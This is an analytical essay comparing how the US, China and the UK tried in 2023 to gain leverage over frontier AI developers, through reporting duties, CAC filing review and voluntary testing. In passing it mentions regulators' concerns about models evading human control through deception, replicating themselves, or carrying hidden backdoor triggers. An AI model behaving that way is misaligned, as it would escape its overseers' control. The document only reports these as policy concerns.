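# US Reporting, Chinese Filing and British Voluntary Testing: Which 2023 Design Gave Governments Leverage over Frontier AI?

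## What the three governments did in 2023, and what leverage means

Between April and November 2023, the United States, China and the United Kingdom each chose a way of dealing with the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The United States ordered developers to report on the models they were training. China required companies to assess the security of their public AI services and file those services with the internet regulator. The United Kingdom asked companies to let government researchers test their models, but companies could refuse. People still disagree about which arrangement gave a government the most practical power over the models, partly because they mean different things by power.

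A frontier model usually means a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. General-purpose means that one model can write prose, produce computer code, translate and answer questions about pictures, whereas a narrower system might only play Go. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for its 2023 summit, gave the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a frontier model as a highly capable model that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon. The definition uses "could" because nobody can reliably tell in advance which models will have such abilities.

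They also admitted that their definition was too loose for a regulator to apply. A government that wants to write rules therefore needs a stand-in that it can count or observe. The Americans used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Chinese looked at whether a company offered a service to the public. The British didn't need a legal criterion because they were imposing no duty on anyone.

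### The events of 2023

China moved first. It already had rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and had completed the latter on 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. According to *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023), officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, judged the new rules inadequate for chatbots and began drafting again. They published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023. The final text is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August.

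President Biden issued the American order on 30 October. The British government opened an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries attending agreed that day to the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on the risks and opportunities of AI. A group of governments and ten companies set out the testing arrangement in a separate statement on 2 November.

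The American design was a reporting duty. The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model above a very high level of training compute. The reports had to cover training plans, the protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of red-teaming, deliberate attempts to make a model behave dangerously. The reporting provisions did not require companies to wait for a reply before going ahead.

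China regulated generative AI services offered to the public. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms if their services could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a provider submits its service to the CAC and waits for acceptance before launching it. The April draft, available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), also covered research and development, and it required an assessment and a filing for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final text exempts companies and research institutions that build or use the technology without offering it to the public.

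The British design depended on the companies' consent. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced in April. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government told Parliament that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. The institute needed access to the companies' systems to do its work. Leading companies had promised the taskforce that access earlier in the year, but the government committed only to "seek" the same for the institute.

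### Why a government starts behind the developer

All three designs addressed the same problem, which is that outsiders know much less about a model than its developer does. The developer knows what data it used, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), much of this stays undisclosed, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as protecting trade secrets or keeping the model secure. Outsiders cannot easily work it out themselves. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nobody can rebuild one just to check it, and the leading companies keep systems for internal use that are more capable than anything they sell.

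As a result, companies examined their own products in 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said at Bletchley that governments should not rely on companies to "mark their own homework", according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Legislators were affected too. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper, points out that early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not cover foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models.

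The developer's advantage has limits, however. The UK government's discussion paper observed that users and researchers often discover abilities that testing before release had missed. A company can therefore report everything it knows in good faith and still omit abilities it has not found. On a few subjects, the state knows more than the company does. The UK government argued that only governments can test for certain national security threats, because the tests draw on highly sensitive knowledge. A government that receives a developer's reports therefore gets different information from one that tests the model itself, and neither approach can fully replace the other.

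### Reporting, filing, licensing and voluntary access

Under a reporting duty, a developer breaks the law if it withholds the specified information. Once it has reported, it may release the model regardless of what officials think of the report, unless another law prohibits the release.

Under licensing, an activity is unlawful until the government approves it. Anderljung and colleagues contrast this with ordinary enforcement, in which an authority penalises a company after it has broken a rule. They would reserve licences for the riskiest work, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate, and they warned that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes a demanding version called approval regulation, in which a company would need to demonstrate safety through experiments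 before the regulator let it sell a model or, in some cases, train one. None of the three governments adopted such a system for frontier models in 2023.

Filing is harder to classify. The Chinese central government dealt with administrative permits in a separate article, which requires providers to obtain one wherever another law demands it, suggesting that the drafters did not think of filing as a permit. The April draft required the assessment and the filing before any public service, but the corresponding article of the final text does not mention the order. Yet a company that cannot launch until the CAC accepts its filing is in much the same position as a licence applicant. How closely filing resembles licensing depends on what the CAC does with the filings it receives, which cannot be determined from the wording of the rules.

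Under voluntary access, a company can legally refuse testing, restrict what the testers see or stop cooperating later. The government has to rely on persuasion, the usefulness of its testers, the company's concern for its reputation and perhaps the possibility that a refusal might lead to legislation. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said at the summit that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability". Anderljung and colleagues also doubted that self-regulation would be enough, but thought it useful in a fast-moving field because voluntary schemes can build the expertise and testing methods that formal regulation later needs.

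### What leverage means

Leverage here means a government's practical ability to learn about a model, examine it, delay or stop its release, and get it changed. A government learns about a model when it receives information that someone else has produced, for instance that a large training run is under way or that a company's own tests went badly. It examines a model by putting it through tests the government chooses, so that officials no longer depend on the developer's account. Stopping a release includes making a developer withdraw a model that is already out. A change might be a new safeguard, different training data or a repaired weakness.

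A government may have one of these abilities and lack another. A developer may fix a fault that government testers have found simply because it doesn't want to release a model with that fault, even though the testers could not have stopped the release. An official with the power to block a release may be unable to tell whether the model is dangerous. The word "practical" is meant to cover both cases. A legal power gives less leverage than it appears to on paper if nobody has the staff or the will to use it, while an informal request gives more if companies regularly grant it.

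All four abilities require an arrangement that covers the models that matter and that lasts. A rule can miss those models because they fall below a threshold, come from abroad or are never released. A later president can revoke an executive order, and a company can drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes burdensome.

A government can be good at learning about harm but poor at preventing it, as a case from medicine shows. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance before 633 crates went out across the country. A month later doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths. Only then did an outside laboratory test the product for toxicity, and it found a poison used as antifreeze. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its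 inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining stock, but more than 100 people died. The authorities learned from the doctors' reports what nobody else had found out, but those reports could not prevent the first sale.

Congress responded in 1938 with a law that made companies submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. The FDA could now block a drug, but it had less power to examine one. It had 60 days to refuse a drug and could not check whether the drug worked. These limits lasted until 1962, when Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials for both safety and effectiveness.

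Like accident reporting, the American order did not require developers to get approval before release. But accident reports arrive after the harm, whereas the order called for information while a model was still being trained or even planned. In principle, it could have given officials a warning that the doctors of 1937 could not give.

### Three different aims

The governments also had different aims. The American order covered jobs, civil rights, privacy and other matters, but its reporting duty was narrower. The Biden administration attached it to "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are models that help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control through deception.

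Chinese officials cared most about what the public would read and see. Sheehan, working from the April draft and the earlier rules, writes that the overriding goal of China's AI regulation is control of information and the political and social stability that the Communist Party expects from it. The text supports this, since its first requirement for services is to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", followed by a ban on content that incites subversion or separatism. Other items deal with discrimination, intellectual property and personal privacy, and Sheehan notes that many of the people who shaped the rules were wrestling with the same social problems as their counterparts abroad. Chinese leaders also wanted a strong domestic AI industry, which was in tension with strict controls.

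British ministers said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. They planned tests for misuse, harm to society, weak safeguards and loss of human control, but did not intend the tests to certify any system as safe.

A fair comparison has to separate a government's leverage from the purpose it serves. If the CAC holds back a chatbot because of its answers on Chinese politics, that is evidence that the CAC can stop a release, but not that anyone checked whether the chatbot could help make a weapon. Disliking the censorship is no reason to count the power as smaller. Sheehan similarly argues that regulatory tools such as disclosure rules and model audits can serve either authoritarian control of speech or democratic oversight.

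But the separation is never complete, because officials become good at what they practise. CAC staff reportedly understood little of the technical detail when they first met companies to discuss algorithm filings under the earlier rules, and company representatives resorted to metaphors. An agency with years of experience judging online content could not have started judging biological or cyber risks just by changing the questions on a form.

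## The case for compulsory reporting: the US order

Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 sets out the whole American reporting duty in less than a page. It gave the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, 90 days to start requiring reports from developers, who had no duty to report until her department imposed one.

### What companies had to report

Companies had to disclose any covered training they were doing or planning. The Biden administration also required them to report how they protected the training process, both physically and against hackers. An intruder who tampers with the data or the code can change how the finished model behaves, and its users may never notice.

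Model weights are the numerical parameters that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying for the training or being monitored by the developer. Companies had to report who owned the weights, who possessed them and what measures protected them. The owner and possessor can differ, for instance when a developer keeps its model on another firm's servers.

The order required companies to report their red-teaming results and describe what they had done to meet their safety objectives, such as changes that improved the model's performance on the tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency inside the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance on how to test. Until that guidance was ready, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done on whether the model made biological weapons easier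 for non-state groups to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, could be used to influence real or virtual events, or could replicate itself.

A company that had never tested for biological risks could therefore truthfully report that it had no results. Even for the period after NIST's guidance, the section required companies to report results from "relevant" tests but did not directly order anyone to run them. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, refers to "testing and reporting requirements", but the section's wording supports only the reporting requirement.

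The last item covered computing clusters, large groups of linked machines in a single data centre. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed one had to report its location and total computing power, including firms that trained no models of their own. The department could then learn where someone was able to train a frontier model even if no one had reported a plan to do so. Numerical thresholds determined which models and clusters counted. A neighbouring provision called for similar reports from cloud providers about foreign customers.

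Section 4.2(a) required information "on an ongoing basis" but did not link any report to a release date. It gave officials no power to approve or refuse a model, or to order a company to wait. The White House, however, promised in its fact sheet that the measures would ensure systems were safe "before companies make them public", as quoted in BizPac Review's *Biden admin unveils unprecedented AI executive order on safety and equity* (2023). Shepardson (2024), writing for Reuters, also reported that developers would have to share test results before release.

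### A Cold War survey power

A president can impose duties on private companies by order only if the Constitution or Congress grants the power to do so. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 after the Korean War began and which originally covered even wages and prices. Congress had reauthorised it 53 times by late 2023, according to *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Covington pointed out that the order did not specify which part of the Act it was using.

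The relevant part of the Defense Production Act is section 705, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the US Code. It lets the president obtain information, require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this authority covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

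The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, uses this authority to survey industries. The governing regulation, *15 CFR Part 702*, describes a typical questionnaire, which asks about a firm's facilities, suppliers, customers, employees, finances and research. BIS uses the answers to study a whole sector, and it tells respondents that it treats their forecasts as speculative and uses them only in aggregate. Firms have to reply, even if they have a confidentiality agreement with a customer.

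Mandatory reporting on frontier models required a broader use of this power, because officials wanted continuing information about individual models and especially about plans. BIS explained the connection to defence in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Makers of aircraft, tanks, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, and BIS argued that they would need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. The government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building such models and whether it should stimulate more development. It needed test results because an unreliable model could cause deaths in military use, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. The defence industry also had to prepare for adversaries who would use such models, so the reporting also had to cover biological weapons,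 hacking and self-replication.

Some of these steps are easier to accept than others. A model's reliability for a military supplier is a familiar subject for a defence survey. The risk of a commercial chatbot helping a terrorist is clearly a matter of national security, but it is less closely connected to industrial capacity.

Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that Biden had stretched the Act beyond its purpose. Presidents had used it to expand mining, speed up the Trans-Alaska Pipeline and hurry the production of vaccines and ventilators. Those were tangible goods that the country urgently needed, whereas AI was not in short supply. Mehra conceded that section 705 is broadly worded, but maintained that it lets the government gather information only for the Act's own purposes. A court might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find a power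 of great economic or political significance in a statute unless Congress clearly granted it.

Part of this argument does not apply to the reporting duty. Mehra treats the labelling of AI content, discrimination and the displacement of workers as purposes of the reports, but the quoted phrases come from the order's opening sections, which introduce the administration's entire AI policy. None of the four test subjects named in section 4.2(a) concerns labelling or jobs. Mehra also thought that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. The disagreement is therefore narrower than whether a president may compel AI companies to report at all.

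Mehra's point about motive is harder to answer. On this view, the reports looked more useful for designing future regulation than for producing or protecting anything the armed forces needed. Commerce officials gave this view some support in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), where they used the language of a product regulator, calling the information vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

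Other observers were less troubled. The Center for American Progress (2024), a think tank, listed the Act among the existing powers that the White House could use to deal with AI, and Morrison Foerster left the question of authority open. A reporting duty confined to weapons, hacking and theft probably had a reasonable chance in court, because Congress wrote section 705 broadly. An attempt to use it to hold back a model would have had a much smaller chance, because the section only gives the government power to gather information.

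### The surveys of 2024 and the unfinished rule

Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reported on 26 January that Raimondo had told an event held by Stanford University's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the Act. BIS later said it had issued a mandatory survey that same day to companies it had identified as developing or planning covered models. This does not quite match Shepardson's report on 29 January that the department would send its requests "soon". Companies would have 30 days to respond, and Raimondo told Reuters that a company unwilling to comply would be "a red flag for me".

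The White House presented the duty as already working. In a fact sheet of 29 January, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), it announced that agencies had used the Act to "compel" reports on models, safety tests and clusters. BIS later described the exercise as a pilot survey. BIS still needed a rule requiring companies to report regularly, and it proposed one in September 2024, with public comments due by 11 October.

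Under the proposal, a company would check four times a year, on the 15th of January, April, July and October, whether it was carrying out a covered training run or acquiring a covered cluster, or planned to do so within six months. If so, it would notify BIS by email. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would get 14 days to complete an inadequate answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

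The questions would cover the subjects in the order, plus any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about risks of concern to national security. BIS listed this addition among the order's requirements, although the order does not contain it. The addition would have made the duty considerably more useful, because officials could have followed up on unexpected answers without waiting for a new form.

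BIS proposed no new penalties because its survey regulation already had some. The agency could subpoena a company that failed to answer, and if the company still refused, the government could ask a federal court to compel an answer. Anyone who wilfully failed to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but executives would presumably take the risk of prison or contempt of court more seriously.

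The US Code also lets the president seek an injunction against anyone who violates the Act or a rule made under it. The president could have used this power only against a breach of the reporting duty, not to stop a release.

The United States carried out a compulsory survey, but BIS never finished the rule that would have required quarterly reporting. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year* (2024) listed test results, training plans and clusters among companies' disclosures, but the rule was still only a proposal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The rule would have become section 702.7 of the federal regulations on commerce, but in July 2026 that part still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR's *Title 15*, the government's online edition.

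### Why begin with reports?

Supporters of the order argued that a government has to know what is happening in frontier AI before it can regulate it sensibly. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that reporting would help officials "understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems". Researchers had made similar arguments. Anderljung and colleagues wanted registration and reporting to keep regulators informed about frontier development, along with safety standards and ways to enforce them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* argued that better information would let policymakers write more targeted rules.

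The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, applied the same reasoning to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In a 2024 report, it found too little evidence about their added risks to settle on restrictions. It recommended that the government build expertise and gather evidence while keeping the option of restricting some future models. Executive Order 14110 also gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to report on models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of regulating or overseeing the models' training, release and use.

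This is a good reason to collect information, but the more openly officials described reporting as a first step towards regulation, the more they supported Mehra's charge that they were using a defence-supply law for something else. Section 705 also bars officials from disclosing confidential answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it would have kept the evidence for a future law largely inside the executive branch, when Congress would have had to write that law.

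Supporters could also point out that a duty covers every company above the threshold, including those unwilling to make a pledge. Many leading developers had already promised some disclosures about safety, so for them the order mainly added a legal consequence for stopping. It mattered more for a company that had promised nothing, or one that might stop disclosing under pressure from competitors. A developer that alone discloses bad results may lose ground to rivals that keep theirs private, and a common duty reduces that disadvantage.

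But the duty applied only to reporting, and the Commerce Department had to ask developers for permission to test models itself. The department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) listed the compulsory reports alongside testing by the department's US AI Safety Institute, which had signed agreements with two leading developers. Within a year of the order, the United States was supplementing compulsory reports with voluntary access like Britain's.

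The government has legal means to check what companies tell it, although critics of self-reporting say it cannot. Section 705 allows officials to inspect records and take sworn testimony, and in an ordinary BIS survey a responsible person certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of the firm's knowledge. Cluster reports would provide another check, especially where one company owned the machines and another trained the model. If a data centre's owner reported a huge new cluster and its main customer reported no training plans, officials would have reason to ask about the mismatch.

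The objection is much stronger when applied to the quality of the tests. A company can run a weak test, report the result honestly and appear to have a safe model, and inspectors would find that its records matched its report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, made a related point in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, advising that outside testers need sufficient access, independence, expertise and resources to examine a model properly. NIST's guidance might have raised the standard of companies' own tests. The order told the Department of Energy to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats, but section 4.2(a) gave the department no right to use them on a company's model.

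Timing was perhaps the design's most distinctive advantage. A company that reports a planned training run gives officials time to ask about security before there are any weights to steal. Testing a finished model may be too late for some dangers, because thieves can steal the weights before the public has heard of the model, and the developer may already be using it internally. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has likewise argued that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

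The quarterly calendar would have weakened this advantage in some cases. If a company decided on 20 April to begin a training run on 1 May, its next notice would be due on 15 July. Even if BIS sent questions that day, the company could take until 14 August to answer, three and a half months after the run began. A company could also test a model in late May and release it in June, and BIS might not receive the results until after the July notice. Companies usually have to arrange chips and electricity for their largest runs well in advance, so most of these runs would probably have appeared in an earlier report. BIS asked the public whether a different schedule would produce more timely information. Still, the proposal did not guarantee notice before release, which the White House had promised.

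Finally, under a reporting rule a company does not have to wait for an official to read its submission, which matters in an industry where rivals release new models within weeks of one another. Mehra warned that compliance could still delay products and put American firms at a disadvantage, but gave no figure for the cost. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined, and thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Divided among 15, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks' work for one person. Even if the true burden were several times higher, the paperwork would hardly have slowed a company that could afford to train a frontier model.

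A more serious drawback is the risk of a leak. BIS would have held the locations of the largest clusters, descriptions of how companies protected their weights, and accounts of dangerous abilities they had found. It acknowledged that this information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. Foreign intelligence services would have had good reason to target these records.

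Because companies did not have to wait for approval before releasing a model, officials could also do little about a worrying report. If a company disclosed that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and intended to release it anyway, officials could ask more questions, try to persuade the company not to release it, or look for another law to stop the release.

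## The case for review before release: China's filing system

A Chinese company cannot open a chatbot to the public until the CAC accepts its filing, yet no article of the Interim Measures explicitly requires the CAC's approval before launch. Officials created that requirement in practice, using one short article and an older registry. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from lawyers, company employees and a technical document on testing.

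### Article 17 and its trigger

In Article 17, the Chinese central government required assessment and filing only for generative AI services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", and told providers to file under the regulation on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022.

The trigger phrase comes from rules on internet services that the CAC issued in November 2018, before the chatbots. *CAC Releases Regulation on Security Assessment of Internet Information Services*, a summary by the trade group USITO, lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, video clips and mini-apps among the services covered. A translation by the China Media Project also includes a catch-all for any other service that gives the public a channel for voicing opinions or can engage people in particular activities. These definitions plainly suit a platform where many people talk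 to one another, but a chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, so a company might have argued that the phrase did not apply.

The CAC seems to have settled the question by reading the phrase broadly. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives the best account. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. They indicated that the CAC generally includes all public-facing products, including image generators and models that customers reach through a programming interface. Some industry insiders had even seen it include products meant only for businesses.

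The April 2023 draft had no such trigger. The CAC wanted to see an assessment before firms launched their services to the public, Ye (2023) reported for Reuters in *China proposes measures to manage generative AI services*. The final text is also gentler in other ways, according to the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. The draft required providers to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, while under the final version they need only take effective measures towards accuracy. The draft also gave a provider three months to retrain a model that had produced illegal content. The final text keeps the duty to correct the model but drops the deadline.

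The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six other central bodies also signed the final Measures, including those in charge of science, industry and economic planning. Zhang concludes that officials who wanted to develop AI had prevailed over those who wanted strict control, which is a fair reading of the text. For consumer chatbots, however, the broad interpretation of Article 17 restored much of what the drafters had removed.

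Other articles give officials powers over a service that is already running. Article 19 requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and supply technical help and data. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Article 21 leaves penalties mainly to other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws don't cover a violation, officials can issue a warning, criticise the provider publicly or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the CAC to ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against it, which in practice would mean blocking it.

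China could therefore have examined and suspended chatbots even without a filing system. But those powers work best once a service is public, when users may already be sharing screenshots of an embarrassing answer.

### How a registry became an approval

The regulation that Article 17 refers to lets a provider file its algorithm up to ten working days after starting a service. Read literally, this would allow a company to launch a chatbot before filing.

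That would have been normal for a Chinese filing system. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, describes a long tradition of such registries, which cover everything from construction projects to the colour of each car. They are meant to create a record and are explicitly not licences. The first entries the CAC published in its algorithm registry, in August 2022, contained only brief, nontechnical descriptions. Companies gave the CAC more information in private. The CAC's user manual shows forms with fields for the datasets used in training, whether the input data included biometric features or personal identities, and an uploaded security self-assessment.

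When generative AI services arrived in 2023, officials began withholding acceptance of filings until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security, according to Sheehan. At first this was an informal exchange between companies and regulators. By 2024, lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise were describing two parallel procedures. The ordinary algorithm filing was still easy and largely a formality. For public-facing generative AI, officials had added what the lawyers called the large-model filing, which was much harder and involved repeated testing of the model.

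The CAC does not use that name, and it had published little evidence of the procedure. One sign was that it announced accepted generative AI models separately from the algorithm registry, in a list compiled from its provincial offices' announcements. A lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

### A provider's path through the filing

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built a chatbot on its own model. It first makes the ordinary algorithm filing. If officials regard the chatbot as public-facing, the company then makes the large-model filing. The lawyers disagreed about whether companies apply for the second filing themselves or wait for the CAC to ask.

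The company then assembles its documents, which include a security self-assessment, the user service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office, so that officials can test the chatbot before its public release. Some lawyers said the CAC had contracted this testing out to other organisations, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones.

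If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company adjusts the model and officials test it again, sometimes over several rounds. The central CAC is also involved, but accounts differ on how it and the provincial offices divide the work. Some of Bit Wise's sources believed that provincial offices ran their own tests, while others believed that they only forwarded the documents to Beijing. Both may be right if practice varies by province. Once the CAC is satisfied, the provincial office announces the filing on its WeChat account, the central CAC adds it to the national list, and the company has a filing number to show its users. Officials appear to stay in touch with the company after the launch, much as they do with social media platforms.

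One lawyer remarked that a company cannot really fail this process, because it can always change the model and try again. A company may therefore wait a long time without ever receiving a refusal it could dispute. The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot count the companies that gave up or are still trying.

### What a model has to pass

In February 2024 a national committee on cybersecurity standards published a technical document, TC260-003, that sets out fairly exactly what providers should test in the self-assessment they file. Some of the companies subject to these requirements helped write them. The document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu among its drafters, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

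The document lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the image of the state, promoting terrorism and spreading false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, gender or health. Five are commercial, including breaches of intellectual property and trade secrets, and seven concern personal rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information.

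A provider has to build a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight political and content risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, and should update it weekly. The provider also writes its own banks of test questions, draws random samples from them and measures the results.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% free of the 31 risks |
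| Training data, checked with software | 10% of all the data | 98% free of the 31 risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |

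The provider has to reach the 90% mark three times, with people, keywords and a classification model each judging a sample of answers.

The two refusal tests create opposite incentives. A company could make a chatbot politically safe by having it decline every question about China, but it would then fail the last test. The question bank for that test has to cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender and health. The authorities evidently want chatbots to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder to achieve than having them refuse.

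A pass mark of 90% is less strict than it sounds because the provider pools all the risks into one score. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains the minimum of 50 on inciting subversion, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass that test. The same would be true of any rare but serious danger, so a regulator who cares about one particular danger has to test for it separately.

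At least three senior people must sign an in-house report, including the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment. The document allows a company to report that it only partially meets the requirements if it explains why and says what it plans to do. Officials decide whether to accept such a report.

On 1 November 2025, a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took over the technical document's role. It keeps the 31 risks and the 90% pass mark, and says that it supports filing and registration. It moves the question banks, the keyword library and the numerical refusal rates into an appendix of reference methods, which presumably gives companies more room to choose their own methods. The standard is stricter in other respects.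 The question banks in the appendix must cover every language and content type the service supports, and providers must regularly inspect their models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, questioned how far anyone could enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers and how quickly they release models.

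### Officials' own tests

If the CAC relied only on these self-assessments, its design would share the main weakness of the American one, because companies would still design and grade their own tests. The evidence that officials run their own tests is therefore very important.

The *Financial Times* reported on 17 July 2024, in an article quoted at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, that the CAC had forced ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others to take part in a review. Officials asked each model batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said that a special CAC team carried out the audit in a conference room at the company's office. The company did not pass the first time, and "the reason wasn't very clear", so its staff asked their peers at other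 firms. It passed on the second attempt, after a process lasting months.

These recollections are anonymous, and *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024), a Euronews article, relied on the same newspaper report. But Bit Wise's interviews with lawyers are a separate source, and they also describe officials testing models before release and sending companies back to make changes. The two accounts differ on details, such as whether testers visit an office or log in from their own, possibly because they describe different provinces or months.

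### Is the filing a licence?

Sheehan and Zhang, both scholars of Chinese AI policy, have described the system as changing in opposite directions. Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun treating filing more like licensing. Zhang agreed that the Measures had created a licensing requirement, but argued that it had become less strict since late 2023. Citing interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong that December, Zhang reported that many AI firms now merely registered their security assessments with local CAC offices.

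The later evidence favours Sheehan, at least for products aimed at the public. Bit Wise's interviews took place four to six months after Zhang's, and the *Financial Times* published its report later still. Both found officials testing models and withholding acceptance. Zhang's lawyers may still have been right about some filings. There were two procedures with similar names, and a company whose product needed only the ordinary algorithm filing would have found it a formality. Officials in some provinces may also have been more relaxed than those in others.

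For a public chatbot, the large-model filing works much like a licence, although it lacks some of the usual features, such as a clear list of grounds for refusal. Their absence makes the filing weaker as law, but it doesn't clearly reduce the government's power over developers.

### Why permission gives leverage

The argument for the Chinese design starts from the fact that a company needs the CAC's acceptance to serve Chinese consumers, whereas the CAC does not need any particular company to launch. An official who dislikes a model's answers can leave the filing unaccepted without having to persuade anyone, go to court or look for another law. Waiting hurts the company because it has already paid to train the model and its rivals may be winning users.

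Unlike the US Commerce Department, the CAC can insist on questioning the model itself and can make the company wait until the answers improve. Test results have consequences because acceptance depends on them, and officials are better informed when they decide whether to withhold acceptance because they have seen the model's answers.

Much of the effect probably comes before any official is involved. A developer that expects the review will filter its training data, compile its keyword lists and train its model against its own question bank, because failing a round causes delay. TC260's 2024 document also put pressure on developers that supply other firms. A provider that builds on someone else's foundation model must choose one already on file, so a developer has a commercial reason to file even if most of its revenue comes from other companies.

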